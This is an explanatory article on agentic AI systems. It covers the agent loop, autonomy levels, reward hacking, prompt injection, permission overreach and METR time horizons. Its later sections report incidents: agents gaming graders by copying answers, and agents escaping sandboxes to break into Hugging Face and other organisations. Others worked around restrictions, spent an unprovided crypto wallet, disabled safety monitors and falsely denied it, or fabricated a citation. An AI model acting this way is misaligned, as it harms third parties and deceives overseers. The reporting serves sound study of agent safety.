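# Agentic AI systems and chat models: what agents can do, why developers race to build them, and how their release dates shift

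## What separates an agentic AI system from a chat model?

An agentic AI system, or agent, is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and takes many actions towards a goal with limited human input. A chat model is a language model that answers a person's messages and leaves any resulting action to that person. ChatGPT was purely a chat model when OpenAI released it in November 2022. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all announced agents that work inside a user's email, calendar and files, some of them unsupervised for hours.

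*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason the difference matters for safety. A chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can run the code itself.

### Tokens, tools and scaffolds

Developers train a language model on vast amounts of writing so that it can generate text. It builds a reply from pieces called tokens, each a likely continuation of the text so far. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The ratio varies between models. AI Toolbox, a site about AI products, puts it at roughly 0.555 words per token for Anthropic's recent Claude models. Developers bill by the token, so the ratio affects what a user pays.

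The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a size of one million tokens for the company's current models, or about 555,000 words at AI Toolbox's ratio. Earlier messages, attached documents, tool descriptions and tool results all take up this space. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. These limits hardly matter in a short chat, but an agent that opens dozens of files fills its window much faster.

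So far this is only text in and text out. What connects the text to the world is the tool call, a structured request that the model writes and other software executes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, works through a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The programmer's application sends the model the question, along with a description of a weather tool that needs a location.
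2. The model returns a request that names the tool and fills in "Paris".
3. The application runs the code and gets a temperature of 25 degrees.
4. The application sends that result back to the model.
5. The model writes the sentence the user reads, or requests another tool call.

The model writes a request and the application decides what to do with it, so the model never contacts the weather service directly. The guide also lists issuing refunds as a possible tool, so the same five steps can be used to move money.

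The scaffold is the software that runs the calls, manages the model's memory and decides when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model receives, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and handles its requests. Many people use "scaffold" for both.

This is how the same model can serve as a chat model or an agent. OpenAI's guide describes a setting that a programmer can switch to "none" to make the model respond as if it had no tools. ChatGPT gained its tools over several years. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority, dates web browsing in ChatGPT to March 2023, image generation to October 2023, and support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other applications, to June 2025.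 The underlying models also improved a great deal over that period, so the scaffold accounts for only part of what ChatGPT can now do.

### One request, two systems

Suppose a sales manager types: "The third-quarter total in our sales spreadsheet is lower than our invoices. Find the error and fix it."

When a manager asks why a spreadsheet total doesn't match the invoices, a chat model returns an explanation. It might list the usual causes, such as duplicate entries, numbers stored as text, or a formula that leaves out the last rows. If the manager pastes in the formulas, the model may identify the specific error, such as a total that adds up rows 2 to 212 when the orders run to row 240. The manager then has to open the file, change the formula, check the new total against the invoices, and send another message if the two still disagree.

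An agent with access to the company's files starts from the same sentence. It makes one tool call to open the spreadsheet and another to open the invoices. With a third, it runs a short script that compares them and finds 28 orders missing from the total. With a fourth, it corrects the formula. It then recalculates, compares again, and reports what it changed. Depending on its settings, it may wait for the manager's approval before saving the file.

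The second version is more convenient, but it removes a chance for the manager to catch a mistake. A colleague may have left out those 28 orders on purpose because they were cancelled, in which case the invoices need correcting. A manager using the chat model sees the formula before changing anything, but one using the agent may learn of the change only afterwards, from a report that describes it as a repair.

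OpenAI sells agents for almost exactly this kind of work. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), its July announcement of the ChatGPT Work agent, describes OpenAI's finance staff using the agent to find source data, move it into spreadsheets, reconcile it and verify the results. OpenAI reports that month-end closing and forecasting went from days to hours. This is a vendor's account of its own product and includes no supporting measurements, but it shows the intended use.

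### Five levels of autonomy

The spreadsheet agent could stop for approval or carry on without it, and that choice has little to do with how good its model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases a five-level scale on that choice. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. It illustrates all five levels with the same agent, the same tools and the same request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

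| Level | User's role | What the user does | The research request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | The user does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user edits the plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
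| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take direct control | The agent does the research and asks which areas to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and supplies passwords | The agent picks its own datasets and pauses only for logins, access keys and a yes to the report format |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity log, with an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report without any input |

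Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and compares it with the car industry's levels for automated driving. The framework adopts the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability and from the range of actions open to it. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has high autonomy, though it can do very little. A powerful agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy. This distinction seems to describe accurately how developers set up products. It fits less well with the test Feng and colleagues propose, in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and then gets more and more help until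 it passes. A weak agent would need more help and so would be assigned a lower autonomy level, whatever its developers had intended.

An agent's level on the scale is also only a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 4 agent that can earn money on its own once its user clicks "approve". In practice, its risks are close to those of a level 5 agent that never asks for approval. They also worry that people will start approving every request without paying attention, so that the approval step no longer protects anyone.

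### What counts as an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different senses since the 1970s, and the leading developers still emphasize different things. OpenAI focuses on the outcome, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic focuses on control, requiring that the model direct its own process and tool use. Darous cites an OECD report from February 2026 that collects around ten definitions. The European Commission and Britain's data protection regulator each have their own, and Darous reads both as broad enough to cover agents that predate generative AI, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

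Staufer and colleagues needed a working rule, because they wanted to document the most important agents on the market as of 31 December 2025. They did not propose a new definition. They took four properties from earlier research and required a system to have all of them:

- Autonomy: the system operates with minimal oversight and makes consequential decisions without continuous input. The minimum is level 2, where user and agent share the work.
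- Goal complexity: it breaks a high-level objective into smaller steps. In practice it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, from a request without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: it changes things in the world as well as talking about them. This means write access to a computer and the ability to choose its own tools.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks. This criterion has no numerical threshold and leaves the most to judgement.

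A requirement of three tool calls is easy to meet, and the spreadsheet agent meets it before changing any cells. Requiring write access probably excludes more systems, since a chatbot that searches the web and summarises the results can make many tool calls without changing anything.

The researchers used language models to search for candidates and found 95, of which 30 met all the criteria. Besides having the four properties, a system had to show at least one sign of impact: 10,000 web searches, 20,000 "stars" from users of the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety and transparency initiatives. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and general-purpose, which ruled out tools that only write code.

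Twelve of the thirty are chat applications with agentic tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are agents that mainly operate a web browser or a device, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which a business builds agents for its own processes. Chat applications mostly run at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On enterprise platforms, a person configures the agent closely, at level 1 or 2, and the agent then runs at levels 3 to 5 when an event such as an incoming email triggers it.

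A single product can span much of that range. Staufer and colleagues put an application's ordinary chat at level 1 and its "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. They warn that users may not realise when a request will trigger real actions.

Usage data also suggest that chat models and agents overlap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, found that 60.3% of Codex turns called an external tool in the week before 11 June 2026, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, which the study treats as the conversational product. The researchers rightly call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency, since one web search to answer a question counts the same as an hour of editing files. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a clean division of products into chat models and agents,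 so it makes more sense to ask how agentic a given use is.

### Few agents come with their own safety tests

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Staufer and colleagues found only four cards specific to an agent: those for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, so the number depends on what qualifies. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 systems and no testing by outsiders for 23. According to the website of the AI Agent Index, developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent for only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy.

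A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute. Even if the model in the sales example passed every test of its written output, the agent could still overwrite the wrong file because its scaffold gave it write access and skipped the approval step.

The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents, so a gap in the Index may mean that a company did the work but didn't publish it. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

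### The main agents of late 2026

The Index stops at the end of 2025, and the market has moved since. OpenAI began retiring Atlas, one of the five browser agents, in July 2026, and moved browsing into ChatGPT itself. Much of the newer activity is in personal assistants that keep working while the user is away, a race that Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, describes. The main products are:

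- ChatGPT Work (OpenAI, July 2026) draws on a user's connected apps and files to produce documents, spreadsheets, slides and websites, and can click and type on the user's own computer.
- Codex (OpenAI) writes, checks and repairs software, and now shares a desktop app with ChatGPT Work and ordinary chat.
- Dots (OpenAI, 29 September) is a personal assistant that works in the background.
- Claude Code (Anthropic) edits files and runs commands from a terminal, mostly for programming but also for general tasks.
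- Cowork (Anthropic) handles longer assignments that involve files and connected apps. Anthropic began merging it into the main Claude app on 16 September, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Work vs Claude* (2026).
- Claude Duet (Anthropic, a research preview since 21 October) checks email and calendars every few hours, drafts replies and follows up on unfinished business such as unpaid invoices.
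- Muse (Meta, 8 September) is a personal agent for consumers that acts across a user's apps.
- The Gemini agent (Google, presented on 8 October) works across Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Chat. Asked to set up a meeting with the organisers of a past event, it can work out who they are from old messages, check their calendars and write to them.

An agent's name does not always identify the model it runs on. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (2026) describes how Google's agent can hand difficult tasks to Claude. The day before Google's launch, Elon Musk announced that his Grok Bot would also choose between models, including Claude, depending on the task.

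## How does an agent carry out a task, and where does it fail?

Whichever model it runs on, an agent works by repeating one short cycle of tool call and result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version inside OpenAI's coding agent. Reduced to pseudocode, the cycle looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat up to the step limit:
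    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    if the rules allow the call:
        result = run the tool call
    else:
        result = refusal, with the reason
    context = context + reply + result
    if context is nearly full:
        context = shorter version of context
stop and ask the user
```

Codex adds several things to the context before the user's request: general instructions, a description of each tool, the folder the agent is working in, and a note on which folders it may change and when it must ask first. One tool is a shell, which runs any command a person could type into a terminal, so it alone is enough to read files, edit them and run programs. Codex confines the shell to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their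 own limits.

The loop normally ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, which may be a report of finished work or a question for the user. This rule relies on the model's judgment that the job is done, which can be wrong. Scaffolds add other stopping rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a second model to check risky tool calls. If the second model refuses three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the scaffold stops the agent and brings in the user. If no user is available, the scaffold ends the program.

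The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends it the whole history every time. If each pass adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about ten million. OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation for any opening stretch of text that hasn't changed, so the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history. But small changes can prevent this reuse, as happened when an early bug in Codex listed the same tools in a different order from one call to the next.

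### A repair in six tool calls

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent with access to the shop's software, "Orders of £50 should get free delivery, but the site still charges for it. Fix it." The agent might take the following steps.

| Pass | Tool call | Result that enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the shop's automated tests | 212 pass and one fails: an order of exactly £50 pays £4.99 for delivery |
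| 2 | Search the code for the delivery rule | Two files contain it, one for the checkout and one for invoice emails |
| 3 | Open the checkout file | The rule gives free delivery above £50, when it should start at £50 |
| 4 | Correct that line | The file saves |
| 5 | Run the tests again | The checkout test passes, but an invoice test now fails because the email still lists a £4.99 charge |
| 6 | Correct the invoice file and rerun the tests | All 213 pass |

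On the seventh pass the model writes a short report with no tool call, and the loop ends.

A chat model has no equivalent for the fifth pass. It might well have suggested the right change to the checkout and stopped there, and the owner would have learned about the problem with the invoices from a customer. The agent learned about it from a test, a few seconds after causing it, and could act on it.

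### Work that outlasts the context window

Six tool calls fit easily into a context window, but an agent can make hundreds for one request. It keeps producing text that might matter later, and something has to choose which text stays in the window. Anthropic calls this context engineering.

The bluntest method is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. Codex users once had to run a command to do this, which produced a written summary. Codex now does it automatically once the history passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted portion that users can't read. Any compression can lose information. If the shop's owner had said at the start to leave the invoices alone, and the shorter version left that out, the agent would carry on without that instruction.

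An Anthropic guide for programmers describes two gentler methods than compaction. The scaffold can clear old tool results, on the reasoning that the agent can always open a file again. The agent can also keep a memory, meaning notes it saves outside the context and reads when it needs them.

Notes matter most when a job runs over several sessions. An engineer quoted in InfoQ (2026) says "every new context window is amnesia". His remedy is to structure the work with a file listing the features to build, compulsory tests, progress saved in small increments, and a start-up script so that every session begins with a working program. The article is about an Anthropic scaffold in which one agent produces the work and another evaluates it, over five to fifteen rounds that can take four hours.

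An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second run of the model with its own fresh context. The subagent might read forty files and return one paragraph, which keeps the files out of the main agent's context. Several subagents can work in parallel. The measured benefit is sometimes small, though. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, for example, reports that subagents gave its Opus 4.6 model a 2.8% improvement on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Delegation also makes every task look as if a person had authorised it, because the subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's request would normally go. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks each task before the main agent hands it over. It also reviews what the subagent did before the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

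When a program offers no tools to call, the scaffold sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with a point to click or text to type, and the scaffold carries that out and takes another picture. This is slow because each click takes a full pass through the loop, but it works on almost any software a person can use. Claude Code could control a Mac's screen by April 2026, according to thezvi's *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*.

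### Training on outcomes

Having a language model alternate between reasoning and acting is an idea slightly older than ChatGPT. *ReAct* (October 2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning, take an action such as looking something up in Wikipedia, and then reason about the result. On two sets of factual questions, this method beat a model that wrote only actions and did about as well as one that reasoned without looking anything up. Combining ReAct with the reasoning-only method worked best.

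*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It found that performance in AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to worsen the results. This is a fair criticism of the 2022 method, but it probably applies less to current agents, because developers now train models directly on multi-step tasks instead of relying on a few examples in a prompt.

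Developers train agents with reinforcement learning. They put the model in a sandbox with a task and some tools, and the model makes many attempts. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores the outcome of each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring sequences of actions more likely. The method is appealing largely because nobody has to write out the correct steps, which nobody may know for a long task.

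Coding suits this method better than almost any other kind of work, which is a good part of why capable agents appeared there first. An automated test can check code in seconds and run thousands of times a day. The work is already text, and mistakes are easy to undo because a sandbox can be reset and programmers already keep earlier versions of their files. A task like negotiating a lease is harder to learn from because the outcome takes weeks to arrive and two experienced people might disagree about whether it was good.

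The method's weakness is that the grader rewards anything that passes its check. The agent in the shop could have got from 212 passing tests to 213 by correcting the delivery rule, or by changing the expected charge in the failing test to £4.99. If the grader only counts passing tests, both attempts get the same reward, and the second takes less work. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking.

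OpenAI found real cases of agents being rewarded for cheating when it investigated how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. This general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. Most of it was fairly mundane, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's history. OpenAI reasonably points out that users often want an agent to find a shortcut, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

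Broken tasks make this worse, because an agent that stops when it meets an impossible task earns nothing, while one that finds a way around it may earn a reward. OpenAI concedes that at the scale of its training it can't ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. The company's figures from ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, suggest how much this matters. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to swap information. Agents with more room to reason also used the message board more often.

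Using a model as the grader doesn't remove the problem. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader marked some of its answers wrong and others right, and did not consistently flag the conduct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning quoted there, argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, which makes it more likely next time. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading. In its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found more than 100 model solutions that it judged to be cheating.

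### How small errors add up

Even an agent that never cheats has to get many steps right. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what came before, and that one failed step makes the whole task fail. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, as it did with the invoice. One step in 100 still goes wrong, but only one in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error. Per-step reliability is effectively 0.999, so the same task succeeds about 90% of the time.

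| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

If an agent's rate of unrepaired errors falls by a factor of ten, it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds of success. Users would barely notice a rise in the success rate on a ten-step task from 90% to 99%, but the same improvement makes a 100-step task likely to succeed instead of unlikely. This is one reason time horizons, the measured lengths of task that agents can complete, can grow faster than a user's impression of the model would suggest.

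However, steps aren't independent, so the simple formula can underestimate or overestimate success. It underestimates success when errors are concentrated in the harder tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are familiar enough that the agent gets every step right, and the other half are hard enough that it gets 98% of steps right. The average is still 99%. Over 100 steps, the agent always succeeds at the first group and succeeds at the second 13% of the time, for an overall success rate of about 57%. The simple formula gives 37%.

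A model becomes less accurate as its context fills up during a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped. Without such training, an agent is more likely to go wrong at step 400 than at step 4, so a reliability figure from short tasks overstates how reliable it will be on long ones.

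The repair rate is the least certain number in the calculation. An agent catches the errors that its checks expose, but it often misses the most important ones. If the shop's owner meant £50 before tax and the agent took it to mean £50 after tax, the agent may well write new tests based on the same misunderstanding, and they will all pass. Mistakes like this happen early and affect all the later work. Some errors, such as deleting a database, also leave nothing to repair.

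### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent can fail even when its user and designers have made no mistake. The programmer Simon Willison describes prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in outside content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. He worries about this more than about agents accidentally deleting the wrong thing.

The attack is possible because everything reaches the model as one stream of tokens. Codex labels the parts of its prompt by role and gives the system's and developer's instructions more weight than the user's. But a model follows these labels only as well as it was trained to, and nothing physically separates an instruction from text that reads like one. A chat model has the same weakness and may write a misleading summary of a poisoned page. An agent that reads the page and has the user's email password can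 do much more damage.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on tests that Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents. In real life, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
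|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

One of the competitors commissioned and published this comparison, so the results should be read with some caution. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser tools for both products, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had updated its automatic review by the time the results came out. Zero successes in 720 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, or higher because the attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can plant text on thousands of pages. Still, the gap between 0.09% and 19.03%, with no added safeguards on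 either side, suggests that a lot depends on how the developer trained the model.

Auto mode adds two more layers. One scans tool outputs and, if it finds something that resembles a planted instruction, attaches a warning before the model reads the output. The other is the second model that checks tool calls. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the web page, so text on the page can't directly affect its decision.

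### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent's mistakes may be irreversible. Anthropic's log of misbehaviour by its own agents includes one that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, and another that tried to restructure a live database. In a later case, an agent in a long session queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs, but Claude Code's auto mode blocked them. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after one of the company's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment, though Amazon blamed human error.

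The traditional protection, asking a person first, works badly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, but Anthropic suspected that many people had stopped reading them. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

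People are probably more careful with their own files than with a stranger's test project, so the 13.6% may be too pessimistic. Anthropic also wanted to make auto mode the default, and did so the same month. But neither point easily explains the decline over a session, and that decline means a human approver falls far short of the nine-in-ten repair rate in the calculation above. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

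### Going beyond the permission given

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. When the company introduced auto mode, it wrote that overeagerness was the common reason in practice and that it had not seen agents pursue goals of their own. For instance, an overeager agent that hits a login error may search the computer for other credentials that the user never offered.

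Overeagerness is hard to police because permission is a matter of interpretation. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, is unlikely to be asking the agent to overwrite the project's history.

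Persistence makes the problem worse. OpenAI told one long-running model to post its results from an optional contest only in the company's internal chat. The contest's written instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, and the model spent an hour getting around its restrictions to do so. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. The failure has something in common with prompt injection, even though there was no attacker, because text the model came across overrode what its users had told it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar cases.

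In June 2026, another OpenAI model paid for something during a test with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Forlini reports that the question of permission came up twice in the model's written reasoning and was settled by treating the funds as "effectively abandoned". This is worse than a misunderstanding, because the reasoning included the relevant concern and still led to the payment.

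The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious case of the year. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents went looking for the answers to the test, escaped their sealed environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that both companies put much of the blame on small operational errors and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

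These tests ran without the protections that customers get. OpenAI later measured how often its models try to compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that the scaffold and instructions used in its commercial products can cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about the products, but it also means that much of the good behaviour comes from the software and instructions around the model. A developer can change or remove these, and the companies routinely leave them out when they test a model's full abilities.

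The incidents OpenAI has published show what kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are. The company had published 19 by mid-October 2026, under a disclosure scheme that Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes as voluntary, so it can leave cases out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed one earlier incident, in which its agents had targeted a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it.

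There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra also resisted prompt injection better. But the overview also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers ask it to. Because the model is harder to monitor, the fall in flags is harder to interpret, although OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within bounds.

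Agents also misreport what they have done. Chat models are known for inventing sources. One OpenAI agent had worked out an answer by itself, but its instructions called for a citation, so it uploaded a file to the web and cited that. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them removed a monitor from a program it was converting, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation.

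## How much more can agents do than chat models?

Despite these failures, the best agents can now finish well-defined software tasks that take a skilled person about a week. A model that has to answer without writing out any reasoning can manage tasks that take a person about three minutes. These figures come from different tests, so their ratio isn't a reliable measure of the gap. Neither figure describes ordinary office work, where agents still do much worse than their benchmark scores suggest.

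### How METR measures a time horizon

Both figures use human working time as the unit. METR introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. People can understand a two-hour horizon without having seen the test, which is not true of most benchmark scores.

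METR first times how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the task counts as a 60-minute task.

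METR then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, describes the remaining steps. A program scores the results. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several human reviewers decide which successes to rescore. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

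The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))
```

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

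Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.69, which means each doubling of task length halves its odds of success.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be only about 73 seconds, so someone who needs near-certain success can expect it only on tasks far shorter than the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks and they would have to be very short.

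An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5 when its estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeatedly gives an agent the same kind of task may therefore find it either very reliable or useless.

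The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task also counts as long only if its length comes from steps that depend on each other, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From minutes to days

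The original paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

The table shows some of the revised estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the revision, is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

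| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
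| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR gave tools and a scaffold to every model in the table, including GPT-4, which most people knew as a chat model. The table therefore shows how much better newer models are than older ones at working as agents, but not how much the tools and scaffold add to any one model.

The revision left the long-run trend alone and made recent progress look faster.

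| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the first row still relies on older figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Growth since 2023 is faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimates for the two retested versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the change in the test, although growth had already sped up on the original tasks.

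Later models soon exceeded what the revised test could reliably measure, too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its page then listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without estimates. METR has limited staff and doesn't promise to cover every release, so a missing model may be more capable than the ones on the chart.

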